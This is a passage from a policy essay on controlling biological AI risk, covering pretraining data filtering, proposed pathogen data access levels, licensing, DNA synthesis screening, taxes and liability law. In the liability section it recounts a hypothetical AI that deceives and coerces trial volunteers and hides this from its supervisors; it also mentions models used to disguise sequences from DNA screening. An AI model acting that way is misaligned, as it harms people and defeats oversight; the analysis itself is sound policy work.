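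Testing for real weapons knowledge would have been hazardous, so the researchers used an existing exam on harmless facts closely related to the dangerous ones. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent on this exam, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance. These models did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

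The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models given safeguards after training. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still not much training, and that anyone able to do some of it could do more. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute. The exam and its accompanying specialised documents cost over $200,000 to make, about twenty times what it cost to train RoseTTAFold. The documents alone cost less, though, and nobody knows how closely the amount a model learns from such a dataset depends on the money spent making it.

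A filtered model can still answer a question if someone gives it a passage containing the answer, and an AI agent with web access may find the passage by itself. The researchers note that in that case a person could have run the same search, so the model may add little. The results are also limited to small models and multiple-choice questions.

Other teams have filtered toxic language out of training text with much less success, and sometimes produced models that were easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies that a model can learn from almost any text. If they are right, data control is better suited to virology than to many other AI risks.

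### A hacking test

Hacking may be one of the abilities that filtering is poorly suited to remove. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large general-purpose model, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

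| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor. It also did little to limit what the public could obtain, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the one Moonshot released.

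One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of coding agents, the released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The removal may also have come too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' similar size that the new one shares a base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the new model may have learned about cyberattacks before Moonshot began removing anything, and its 81 per cent isn't a fair measure of what complete exclusion would achieve.

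Biology could become more like hacking if general-purpose models get better at working out biological designs by reasoning and writing code. Restricting pathogen data would then remove less of the danger. But the ESM3 results suggest that at least some virus-related abilities still depend on specialised data.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Developers who leave out viral data today do so voluntarily and partly by guesswork. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks. Pannu and other researchers have proposed controlling the data before they reach developers.

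Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
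| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with download limits and a record of who used what |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
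| BDL-4 | Which variants of potential pandemic viruses are worse than the natural forms | Screening before access |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and staff would check the results before anything leaves. For the most hazardous data, the trained model would have to stay inside too. Medical researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to analyse patient records without taking copies.

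Nobody has yet used these systems for large AI training runs, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the systems may need special computing clusters. Low compute is an advantage here, because a secure facility that could never host the training of a frontier model could easily host that of a model like RoseTTAFold.

The proposal offers access to the data instead of destroying or hiding them because they are useful. BioNTech and InstaDeep further trained a protein model on spike proteins from the COVID-19 virus, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them, according to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*. A ban on training with viral data would have prevented that work, whereas the proposal would let public-health researchers apply to do it. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Pannu told Axios, while objecting to anonymous downloads that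 nobody can track.

Axios overstated the proposal's support when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), those researchers endorsed an earlier, more general appeal for a system of data access control. That appeal followed a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, and four of the proposal's 12 authors had joined it. The endorsement therefore shows wide support for controlling some data, but not for the proposal's five levels or the restrictions attached to them.

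### Data that are already public

Nobody can withdraw a dataset once people have downloaded it, and much viral data has been free to download for years. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, and their rules would cover only newly created data. *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with Pannu, describes the aim as restricting only the most dangerous functional data.

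Functional data link a pathogen's genes to its traits, such as how easily it spreads or how well it escapes antibodies. Cells and organisms are so complex that a genome sequence alone may not be enough to predict these traits, so a model would also need examples in which someone had measured them. These measurements take laboratory work, money and expertise, whereas code and compute are widely available. These are good reasons to control functional data, especially data that no one has collected yet.

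ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse after their developers withheld sequences and protein structures from training, most of which belong in BDL-1. Neither experiment compared models trained with and without functional data, so the case for the strictest levels rests on a plausible assumption about what such data add.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They write that the framework would need revision if sequences turn out to be enough. It would also be much less useful, because laboratories have shared sequences more freely than other data. They call for experiments that measure how including or excluding particular datasets affects a model. Such experiments are probably the most valuable research anyone could do on this question.

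A rule that covers only new data has little effect at first but may become more effective over time. If laboratories collect far more functional data in the next ten years than they have so far, the rule will have applied to most of the data that exists by then. While a government waits for better evidence, more data becomes public that it can never control.

### Who classifies the data

Officials can measure a training run in FLOP, but they have no comparable unit for how much a dataset would help an attacker. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write classification rules. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify a planned dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review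 the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

The plan is partly a response to the record of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which both funds and oversees much of American biology. Its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Many of its safety rules apply only to the institutions it funds, so private laboratories can ignore them. The Board's rules would apply to everyone, and because the Board would be independent, no funder would judge the research it pays for.

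Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that people will interpret differently, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 also use it. They regard the levels as a first draft and want the Board to replace such language with lists of virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data.

Precise lists would make decisions faster and more consistent, but they would be easier to get around. If a rule applied only to datasets of more than 10,000 measurements, for example, a laboratory could publish two sets of 6,000. The Board would have to count related datasets together and revise its lists often. A tax that charged more for hazardous data would need the same lists.

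### Delay in an outbreak

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to the early weeks of the pandemic. Scientists shared the virus's first genome openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used the early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

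The bare genome would probably have fallen under BDL-1, so a vaccine company could have obtained it by identifying itself. Studies of the spike protein are the greater problem. Many would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, because data on how a virus enters cells and escapes antibodies can be used both to design vaccines and to make the virus more dangerous. If approval had taken two months, as it can at the NIH, some researchers would have received the data around the time the pandemic was declared.

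Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this and would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to decide whether an outbreak is significant, and in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* supports the framework overall and concludes that the exception must take effect quickly, without waiting for a committee.

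An automatic trigger might solve this. Restrictions on data about a new virus could lapse as soon as health authorities confirmed that it was passing between people, and the Board could restore them for later data if the outbreak stayed small. Data released in the meantime would stay public, so an exception that is easy to trigger will sometimes expose hazardous data for no benefit. Given how many people died of COVID-19, that still seems better than risking a delay to a vaccine by making the exception hard to trigger.

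### Data produced abroad

A country that restricts its own data gains little if a foreign laboratory publishes the same measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to agree because none would benefit from the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as an example of international cooperation on data. The project is an encouraging precedent for agreements to share data, since every participant gained. An agreement to withhold data is harder to sustain, because each country's scientists would benefit from breaking it while others complied.

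Withholding data might still help if only some countries do it. Two laboratories rarely collect exactly the same data, so a dataset published abroad doesn't reveal everything withheld at home. EvolutionaryScale filtered ESM3's training data because earlier work had linked a protein model's performance to the number of similar sequences it trained on. If functional data work the same way, halving the amount in public would make the best model trained on public data worse, though perhaps not by half. The benefit disappears if one country publishes a large enough dataset on the viruses that matter most.

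### Could a fee on the data do the same work?

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build a secure computing platform and that usage fees help fund its operation. These fees would only recover costs, whereas a corrective fee, set to match the expected harm, could be far higher.

Suppose a government sells copies of a hazardous dataset to any laboratory that pays, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year. With 50 buyers, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent over five years. With five buyers, those chances fall to about 5 per cent and 22 per cent. A higher fee would reduce the risk by reducing the number of copies. If a leak would cause $100 million in expected harm, charging the first buyer $1 million a year would be a sensible corrective price.

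Once a copy is online, however, anyone can download the data for free, including people who would never have paid $1 million. Raising the fee afterwards affects only those honest enough to keep paying it. Nearly all the harm comes from the first public copy. In Weitzman's terms, the harm curve is about as steep as it can be, and a limit does better than a single price when the curve is this steep.

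A leak would defeat an access rule as well as a fee. But an access rule can determine who holds a copy, and it can often prevent copies from being made, since researchers in a trusted research environment never receive the data. A fee selects buyers by their willingness to pay. A state weapons programme could find $1 million more easily than a university group working on vaccines, so the fee might turn away the safer buyer.

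A government could instead require a deposit, which a laboratory would lose if its copy of the data leaked. This would reward careful storage, and hidden markers in each copy could in principle identify the source of a leak. But Bloomfield and colleagues say that making such markers survive editing and laboratory work is still difficult. Also, no university could post a deposit as large as the harm from a pandemic.

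A fee works better when the data stay inside the secure system, because the operator can charge for every use and exclude anyone who hasn't paid. The fee could discourage trivial projects and pay for better security, but only because the operator had already checked who the users were, approved their projects and refused to let the data out.

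## The record of licensing for dangerous research and AI models

A secure data system depends on checking who its users are and what they plan to do, which is a form of licensing. A tax lets anyone who pays go ahead, whereas a licensing official can delay the work to examine it, attach conditions, or refuse a buyer who is willing to pay.

A government could require a licence to train a biological model, to release it or to use it. A licence to train would apply before there is anything to steal or leak, but a small training run is easy to hide. A licence to release would let officials test a finished model while they can still prevent its spread. A licence to use would apply to each person who wants to run the model. It would work only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers, because nobody can check the users of a file that anyone can download.

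### The Select Agent Program

Much of the evidence on licensing in biology comes from American rules on dangerous microbes. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) traces these rules to May 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law forbade the purchase, and a tax would only have made it more expensive. Harris faked a laboratory's letterhead to open an account, and the collection shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he called to complain about the wait, and police later found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car.

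The first rules, in force from 1997, applied to laboratories that sent or received listed microbes and toxins, known as select agents. In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the anthrax bacterium, but the list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had neither sent nor received it since 1997 did not have to register. Congress then extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses a select agent.

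The original list had 42 entries, and by 2015 it had 65. Officials choose human pathogens for the list by how much harm they do, how easily they spread and whether vaccines or treatments exist. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, which include the Ebola and smallpox viruses. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent needs three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing checks on its staff.

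Anyone who wants access to a select agent must first pass a security risk assessment, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes as an electronic records check by the FBI. The law bars, among others, fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and most nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism. The laboratory must also decide that the person has a legitimate need for the agent.

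According to an overview by the Federal Select Agent Program, inspectors visit each laboratory at least every three years, when its registration comes up for renewal, and announce those visits ahead of time. Between renewals, they visit once if the laboratory's work is simple and every year if it is complex, and they may give a day's notice or none. Complexity is scored on factors including the laboratory's size, its Tier 1 agents and its animal experiments.

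In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, 36 per cent of them academic, and carried out 196 inspections. About 8,900 people had active security assessments, and the programme denied access to 18. It revoked no registrations and received no reports of theft. This is a good record, but it is weak evidence that licensing prevented anything, because such thefts may have been very rare without it. The number of denials is also hard to interpret, since people who expect to fail the assessment may never apply.

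The programme also has known gaps. The Justice Department concluded that the 2001 spores presumably came from a federal laboratory, so the attacker may have been someone a licensing office would have approved. Many select agents live in the wild, where a person with some training can isolate them. Morse cites two microbiologists, Casadevall and Relman, who think the rules help most with organisms such as the smallpox virus, which no longer circulates. A biological AI model that is already online is like a microbe found in the wild, so a licence can do far more about a model that has not been released.

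### What the rules cost research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for damage to research by counting published papers. They compared work on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus with work on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Research on the two select agents grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and institutions. But new authors left the field faster than before, and each paper cost more (figures in Morse).

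| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose too, so something besides the rules was raising costs. If the same background rise affected all three organisms, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Both of these organisms were then under the same controls, so the large gap suggests that much of the anthrax increase had another cause. Morse points out that the study did not examine what kind of research people were doing, and that animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive. Funding also surged after the 2001 attacks, and new laboratories may take years to produce papers.

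Surveys suggest less dramatic effects. About 40 per cent of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and just over 20 per cent said the rules affected their collaborations. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate select agents. Surveys may miss some effects, however. Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them, though Morse considers the evidence incomplete.

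A tax would also make each paper more expensive, but it would raise money that the government could spend usefully. The time scientists spend on a licence's inventories and forms is wasted unless it makes an attack less likely. A licence is therefore worse for society than a tax that burdens laboratories equally, unless it stops enough people whom the tax would not.

### Tiered access to biological models

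A biological AI model is easier to copy than a microbe, but its developer can let people use it without giving them a copy. Developers usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose stricter checks for more dangerous models, and stricter checks for downloading a model than for using it through an API.

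| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
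| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason to need it |

Of the four models, the broad one at level 2 would probably take the most compute to train, so its developer would owe the most under a compute tax. Carter and Butchello place it below two narrower models because they judge risk by what a tool could help an attacker do. They also raise the level if a developer used new experimental data, or if the model can produce working designs very different from anything in nature.

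At level 2, a developer might check only that a user has an email address at a known institution. Level 3 adds a video call or an identity document, and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would also look at grant documents or ask a colleague to confirm the project. DNA suppliers already run similar checks on their customers, and often go further for high-risk orders.

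An API also lets the developer watch for odd patterns of requests and cut off a user, which isn't possible once the model has been downloaded. It can widen access too, because scientists can run the model without powerful computers or programming skills. But somebody has to pay for the computers and staff, and Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that academic groups often lack the money and people for this. They also warned that journals and funders usually expect authors to share their models openly. Checks on affiliation can also favour scientists at rich, established universities over equally legitimate ones in poorer countries. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly, which amounts to a subsidy for safe release.

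The scheme is voluntary, so a developer who ignores it faces no penalty. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues had already argued in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that voluntary checks would be too weak, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and few model developers are experts in biosecurity. They want governments to require evaluation before release for a small class of models, whoever funds them, and to have an agency that can impose safety measures afterwards.

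### Which models would need approval

Bloomfield and Pannu, who later helped design the five levels for pathogen data, proposed that a model should qualify if it is trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of compute, for which they suggest a threshold of 10^26 operations. A model trained with less compute would also qualify if it used especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new functional data on viruses that could cause a pandemic.

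No biological model has yet come close to meeting the compute test, so for now officials would have to rely almost entirely on the data test. They could apply it without first measuring how dangerous a model is, but they would need a clear list of sensitive data.

Limiting licensing to a narrow class of models matters because even a good test wrongly flags some harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new models are hazardous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of hazardous models but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If officials test all 1,000, they will flag nine hazardous models and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five in six refusals will be mistakes. If the data rule first narrows the field to 50 models, including all 10 hazardous ones, officials will flag nine hazardous models and two harmless ones. A tax based on the same test would charge the wrongly flagged laboratories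 large sums, and many of them would stop work just as if officials had refused them a licence.

The number of AI models to license looks manageable, since the Select Agent Program already oversees 230 organisations, and RAND and its partner rated only 13 biological AI tools red. Inspection would be harder. Inspectors can find and visit the special rooms and equipment that a laboratory needs for dangerous microbes, but a laboratory can train a small model without either.

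### Screening orders for DNA

A model produces only information, so an attacker who wants to use it to make a virus still needs DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works like a licence applied when someone buys DNA rather than when a model is built. It applies equally to designs from an approved model, a foreign one or a leaked copy, however much compute the model took to train.

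On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

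The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could change it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. In late 2026, the United States therefore required screening only for people who wanted federal money.

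*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes experts who welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but saw ways around them. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that laboratories already have benchtop machines that make DNA, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but are not required to, and that DNA can be altered without ordering any.

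Biological models may weaken screening. Carter and Butchello describe a study in which Microsoft and partners used such models to disguise dangerous sequences and tested whether screening would still recognise them. The team judged some of its tools and data risky enough to share only through tiered access.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set two targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened, and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28 per cent chance of success. An attacker who knew which suppliers did no screening would almost certainly succeed, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers uncertain about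 which suppliers screen.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider screening necessary but not sufficient, since chemists have been able to make short pieces of DNA for more than four decades. That seems right. Screening is probably the best protection against a model that is already public, but a skilled attacker would still have other routes.

### A licensing system for the largest models

In 2026 the US government gained something close to licensing power over frontier models without a licensing law. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited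 the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A company that knows the government can force it to withdraw a model has good reason to take part in a voluntary review. A tax could not have affected a particular model so quickly, and neither company could have settled the matter by paying.

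The system barely applies to low-compute models. The framework concerns the most advanced models, which come from a few companies that officials can contact directly, whereas most biological models come from universities. Anthropic could withdraw its models because it ran them on its own computers. A similar order to withdraw a model might work on the largest version of ESM3, but not on the smallest, which people have already downloaded.

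A government that delays or restricts a frontier model also indirectly slows one route to building small models, because frontier models can help people reproduce published biological tools. This effect lasts only until a model with similar abilities becomes available elsewhere.

The episode is also a poor model for licensing university laboratories. In November 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A large company can hire lawyers and negotiate, but a research group of six people needs to know in advance which models require approval, what the tests are and how long a decision will take.

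### Many developers and open release

The Select Agent Program shows that universities can work under a licence, but a national licence applies only within one country. Of the 59 publications on biological models that Bloomfield and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had an author in the United States, Britain, China or Germany, and 58 per cent had one in the United States. An agreement among those four countries could therefore have covered much of the field in 2024. The most advanced tools would be harder to cover, since RAND's 57 finalists came from 24 countries.

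A tax has the same problem, because a foreign laboratory that escapes an American licence would also escape an American tax. DNA synthesis screening can partly avoid this problem. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that American rules on market access may lead foreign DNA suppliers to screen, because they want American customers. A government that wants to license or tax a free model that a foreign university posts online has no similar leverage.

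Open release is hard to regulate even when the developer is based in the regulator's country and obeys the law. The training data for the first Evo model, like that for Evo 2, contained no viruses that infect animals or plants. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans within weeks of its open release. Those viruses were from a harmless family, but an official deciding whether to license an open model would have to consider everything that others might turn it into. A tax official would have to put a price on the same possibilities. Either official could favor API access over downloads, by licensing it more readily or taxing it less, but neither could do much once a model had been downloaded.

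### Hazardous tests

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using a harmless substitute for tests that might produce a worse virus. For example, a test could measure whether an AI-controlled robot can build a benign virus without human help. Officials would decide in advance what result counts as dangerous, such as a certain share of the steps completed automatically.

Substitute measures such as the share of automated steps suit a licence somewhat better than a tax, because a tax office has to convert that share into a probability of catastrophe and then into dollars. The pass-or-fail inspections in Weitzman's mining example also suit a licence better. A flat charge on every model trained on listed data would avoid the testing, but so would a licence that depended only on the data.

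Tests also go out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts. One of them observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. A licence or tax based on such research would target models that laboratories had already replaced.

### Slow or captured regulators

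American officials have handled routine work quickly but have been slow to change the rules. The Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 working days to issue an inspection report in 2025, and finished 88 per cent of reports within its target of 30. Nearly all the late ones followed a 43-day lapse in government funding. These figures don't measure how long new applicants wait. The programme's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) describes a revision that took effect in January 2025 after formal proposals in 2020 and 2024, although the law requires a review every two years. The revision removed five agents, which APHIS (2024), the agriculture department agency that helps run the programme, said would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". The White House was also slow with its DNA screening policy, which it issued 15 months after the deadline.

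Inspectors can struggle even with existing rules. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that nearly all the inspectors in its review reported unclear requirements or insufficient training on the checks that laboratories carry out on themselves.

A backlog at a licensing office holds up useful models along with dangerous ones, whereas if a tax office is slow to raise a rate, developers pay the old rate and release their models. Since nobody can recall a published model, delay is the safer mistake for the few most hazardous models, but delaying all the others sacrifices substantial benefits. A government could let low-risk models go ahead automatically after a deadline while still requiring an explicit decision for high-risk ones.

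Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Hopkins lists it among the risks of DNA screening, where companies support compulsory rules. One legitimate reason for their support is that careful suppliers now compete with others that save money by skipping the checks. But an established company may also favour requirements that a new competitor can't afford. With biological models, small university laboratories would be most likely to suffer, because they have no compliance staff.

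Companies lobby over taxes too, usually for lower rates and exemptions. But outsiders can easily see and compare a single published rate, whereas a licensing office makes many separate decisions and may have to keep its security reasons secret. A tax loses most of this advantage if its rate depends on how officials classify each model, because a company can then lobby privately for a lower classification.

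## Liability and insurance in theory and in hazardous industries

Courts apply liability law only after someone suffers harm, so officials don't have to classify each model before its release. A developer that expects to pay for that harm has a reason to take care beforehand. Unlike strict liability, a negligence rule makes the developer pay only if it was careless. Both rules work only if victims can find the developer and the developer has money to lose.

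### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four points: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for all of it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. To illustrate the second point, suppose a university laboratory or a start-up with $10 million plans to release a biological model that has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster. Its own money would cover only 0.001% of the harm.

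Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which makes sense if the developer knows the most about the risk. Developers know what data they used and what their models do well. But few people who build biological models are experts in biosecurity, and developers cannot know who is trying to make a weapon or which skills those people lack. Intelligence agencies may know something about both, so neither developers nor governments are clearly better informed.

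Liability does very badly on ability to pay. The laboratory can't lose more than its $10 million, so its expected payment is $10, compared with an expected harm of $1 million. Victims might also sue the university, which would give its lawyers a reason to check what its scientists release. But even a university with $5 billion could pay for only half a per cent of the damage.

A lawsuit is also unlikely to succeed. Victims would have to show which model the attacker used, but the attacker has no reason to tell them, and a virus contains no record of the software that helped design it. Other people may have modified the model since its release. If victims have a one-in-ten chance of winning, the laboratory's expected payment drops from $10 to $1.

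Suing over software is hard. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, developers disclaim liability in the contracts their users accept, and lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a developer owes. The disclaimers probably wouldn't bind the victims of a pandemic, who never accepted them, but victims would still have trouble proving negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop negligence law for foundation models, partly by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. That would help when a model malfunctions, but not when a biological model helps an attacker, because that model has not malfunctioned.

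Liability is the least expensive instrument to administer. A licensing office has to examine new models every year, and a tax office has to assess them, but courts act only after someone is harmed, so liability costs the public almost nothing if a disaster never happens.

In a 1983 working-paper version, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be "directly constrained in important ways". Releasing a hazardous biological model seems to be such an activity, because liability's lower administrative costs can't make up for a threat of a lawsuit worth only $1. But Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using one, because regulators make mistakes when they lack information, and liability is too weak when some injurers escape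 lawsuits or can't pay. American law already uses both for drugs and medical devices, where product liability operates alongside government review, as an article in Lawfare notes.

### Weil's case for liability over a tax

In principle, a tax avoids the problems of payment and lawsuits because the government collects it before any harm occurs. But the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability for AI. A tax suits carbon because economists can estimate how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Officials can't easily measure how much risk an AI laboratory's decision adds, but Weil expects courts to be able to trace much of the harm from AI to particular systems and the people behind them.

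| Source of harm | Can officials measure the risk it adds? | Can a court trace harm back to it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tonne of carbon dioxide | Fairly well | Almost never |
| A frontier model on its developer's own computers | Poorly | Often |
| A biological model that anyone can download | Poorly | Rarely |

Weil's argument covers the first two rows. A downloadable biological model has the drawbacks of both, so the comparison with carbon is a good reason not to tax it but a poor reason to rely on liability.

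Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe, because the award would bankrupt the developer or the disaster would leave no working court to enforce it. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. These damages would charge developers for the risk of catastrophe before one occurs.

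Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

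0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 plaintiffs would receive $20 million of the $2 billion in punitive damages, or 200 times their compensation. American courts have been reluctant to approve such high multiples, and they normally require proof of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts could relax these rules, or legislators could do so in advance, which would let developers know what to expect.

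A jury would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which is as hard for a jury as for officials setting a tax. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that the jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Strict liability would also reward a developer for finding new precautions, whereas a negligence rule requires only those that careful developers already take.

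### When near misses are rare

The $2 billion award equals the expected harm, so it gives the developer the right incentive only if a near miss is certain to happen. If only one such system in ten led to a lawsuit, developers would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. To correct this, a court would have to divide the expected harm by the chance of a near miss, raising the award to $20 billion.

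The same correction produces absurd results for the laboratory with $10 million, whose model does $1 million of expected harm.

| Chance that the model causes a near miss | Award needed | Share the laboratory could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 million | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Punitive damages would therefore fully deter this laboratory only if near misses were at least 100,000 times as likely as catastrophes. That might be true of a general-purpose system that millions of people use every day, because a tendency to deceive will probably show up in small ways first. It is much less plausible for a model that predicts how viruses mutate, because most users will do ordinary research with it, and failures in that work won't show what a weapons programme could do with it.

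Some near misses would also produce no plaintiffs. If police arrested someone who had used the model to plan an attack, the public would learn that the model was dangerous, but nobody would have an injury to sue over. The government could fine the laboratory instead, but a fine is not an award of damages, and the laboratory would still have only $10 million.

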